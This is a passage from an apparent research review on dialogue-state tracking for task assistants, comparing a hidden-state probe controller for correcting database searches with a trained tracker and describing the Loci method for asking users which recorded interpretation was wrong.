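| Trained T5 tracker | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| State–Action Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
| Searches built from the true state | 98.3% | 42.3% | – | – |

The controller nearly doubled the share of exact searches, but users were no more likely to succeed than with the trained tracker. The controller's main advantages are that it rarely breaks a correct search and takes only 5 to 7 milliseconds per edit, compared with about 100 for the tracker. The tracker, T5-small, is weak by 2026 standards, and a larger one might do better.

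Even nearly perfect searches raised task success only to 42.3%, so most of the remaining failures have other causes. For example, the model still had to write the replies and could leave out information the user wanted. With Llama 3.1 8B, the controller raised success from 15.1% to 21.0%. Nearly perfect searches raised it only to 22.3%, so better state tracking alone would do little more for that model.

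### How much the probe adds

Part of the improvement doesn't require hidden states. Many of the original searches contained values that the database doesn't recognize. Deleting only those values raised the average share of exact searches from 31.8% to 44.5%, which is about two-fifths of the controller's total gain.

To isolate the probe's contribution, Dokme and Heck replayed saved conversations and changed only how the controller chose which slots to edit. The table shows the share of exact searches.

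| How the controller chose the slots | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 51.8% | 43.0% |
| Probe | 70.8% | 64.0% |
| Rules applied to the user's text | 50.1% | 40.6% |
| Probe scores from other conversations | 58.6% | 50.9% |
| Random choice with the same kinds of edits | 53.2% | 48.5% |

Probe scores from other conversations improved results by 7 to 8 percentage points, presumably because they reflect which slots users tend to constrain. Scores from the correct conversation added another 12 to 13 points, so the probe must also provide information about that conversation.

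The text rules did worse than making no edits. They often failed to remove constraints the model invented, because the lack of a matching phrase doesn't prove that the user never expressed a constraint. But these rules were fixed, while the probe learned from thousands of labelled decisions. A text classifier trained on the same decisions would be a fairer comparison.

The probe also can't determine which value to use. Among the omissions sorted earlier, pooled over seven models, the controller corrected 83% of deployment failures but only 13% of binding failures. In 112 of the 198 binding failures, the user's messages contained no usable value.

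### Rewritten and human-written conversations

The simulated users wrote in fixed templates, which could have made it easy for the controller to find values. Dokme and Heck therefore had GPT-4o mini rewrite every user message and repeated the test. The controller's advantage in task success went from 9.9 to 10.0 percentage points, and its advantage in exact searches rose from 30.3 to 32.8 points. However, the rewritten messages had to preserve every value in a recognizable form, so this was a mild test of the rules that extract values.

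The controller helped less with dialogues written by people. On 4,490 turns from MultiWOZ, it raised the share of exact searches from 16.8% to 32.6%. It made a correct search wrong in about 1% of turns, or roughly 6% of the searches that had been correct. The transcripts were fixed, so the test couldn't measure whether users would have achieved their goals.

The main difficulty was that people often accept a suggestion without repeating it. If the assistant proposes a restaurant and the user answers "book it", the name appears only in the assistant's message, which the controller doesn't search. The controller raised the share of exact searches by 27.5 percentage points when the user had stated every value, but by 3.8 points when some values came only from the assistant.

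The controller also handles only one domain at a time. Every simulated goal involved a single domain, and the test on human dialogues left out 1,686 turns with constraints in two or more. The results don't show whether the controller could keep a request for a hotel in the north separate from one for a restaurant in the centre. It also needs a known list of slots, a database of permitted values and labelled training data, so adding a new service would take more work.

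### Asking the user what went wrong

An assistant that can't tell which value is right could ask the user. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes Loci, a method for choosing what to ask about. Loci requires a record of how the assistant interpreted each turn but no access to hidden states. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates which recorded interpretation ruled out what the user wanted.

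In the simplest case, exactly one interpretation is wrong and all remaining options are equally likely. Let N(i) be the number of options that violate interpretation i but satisfy all the others. Then

P(interpretation i is wrong) = N(i) / Σ N(k), with the sum over all interpretations k.

Suppose the assistant has recorded "cheap", "Italian" and "north", and the user rejects its proposal. The database has one restaurant that differs from these preferences only in price, one only in food, and four only in area, so the probability that the area is wrong is 4/6, or 67%. Loci then keeps the interpretation, asks the user about it, or removes it, depending on the probability. Here it might ask whether the user really wants the north.

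In conversations where errors arose naturally, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to recover than the strongest alternative. It can act only after the user has noticed a mistake, whereas the State–Action Controller edits a search before the user sees the results. Morosini and colleagues assumed that users answer the checking questions correctly, which real users may not always do.
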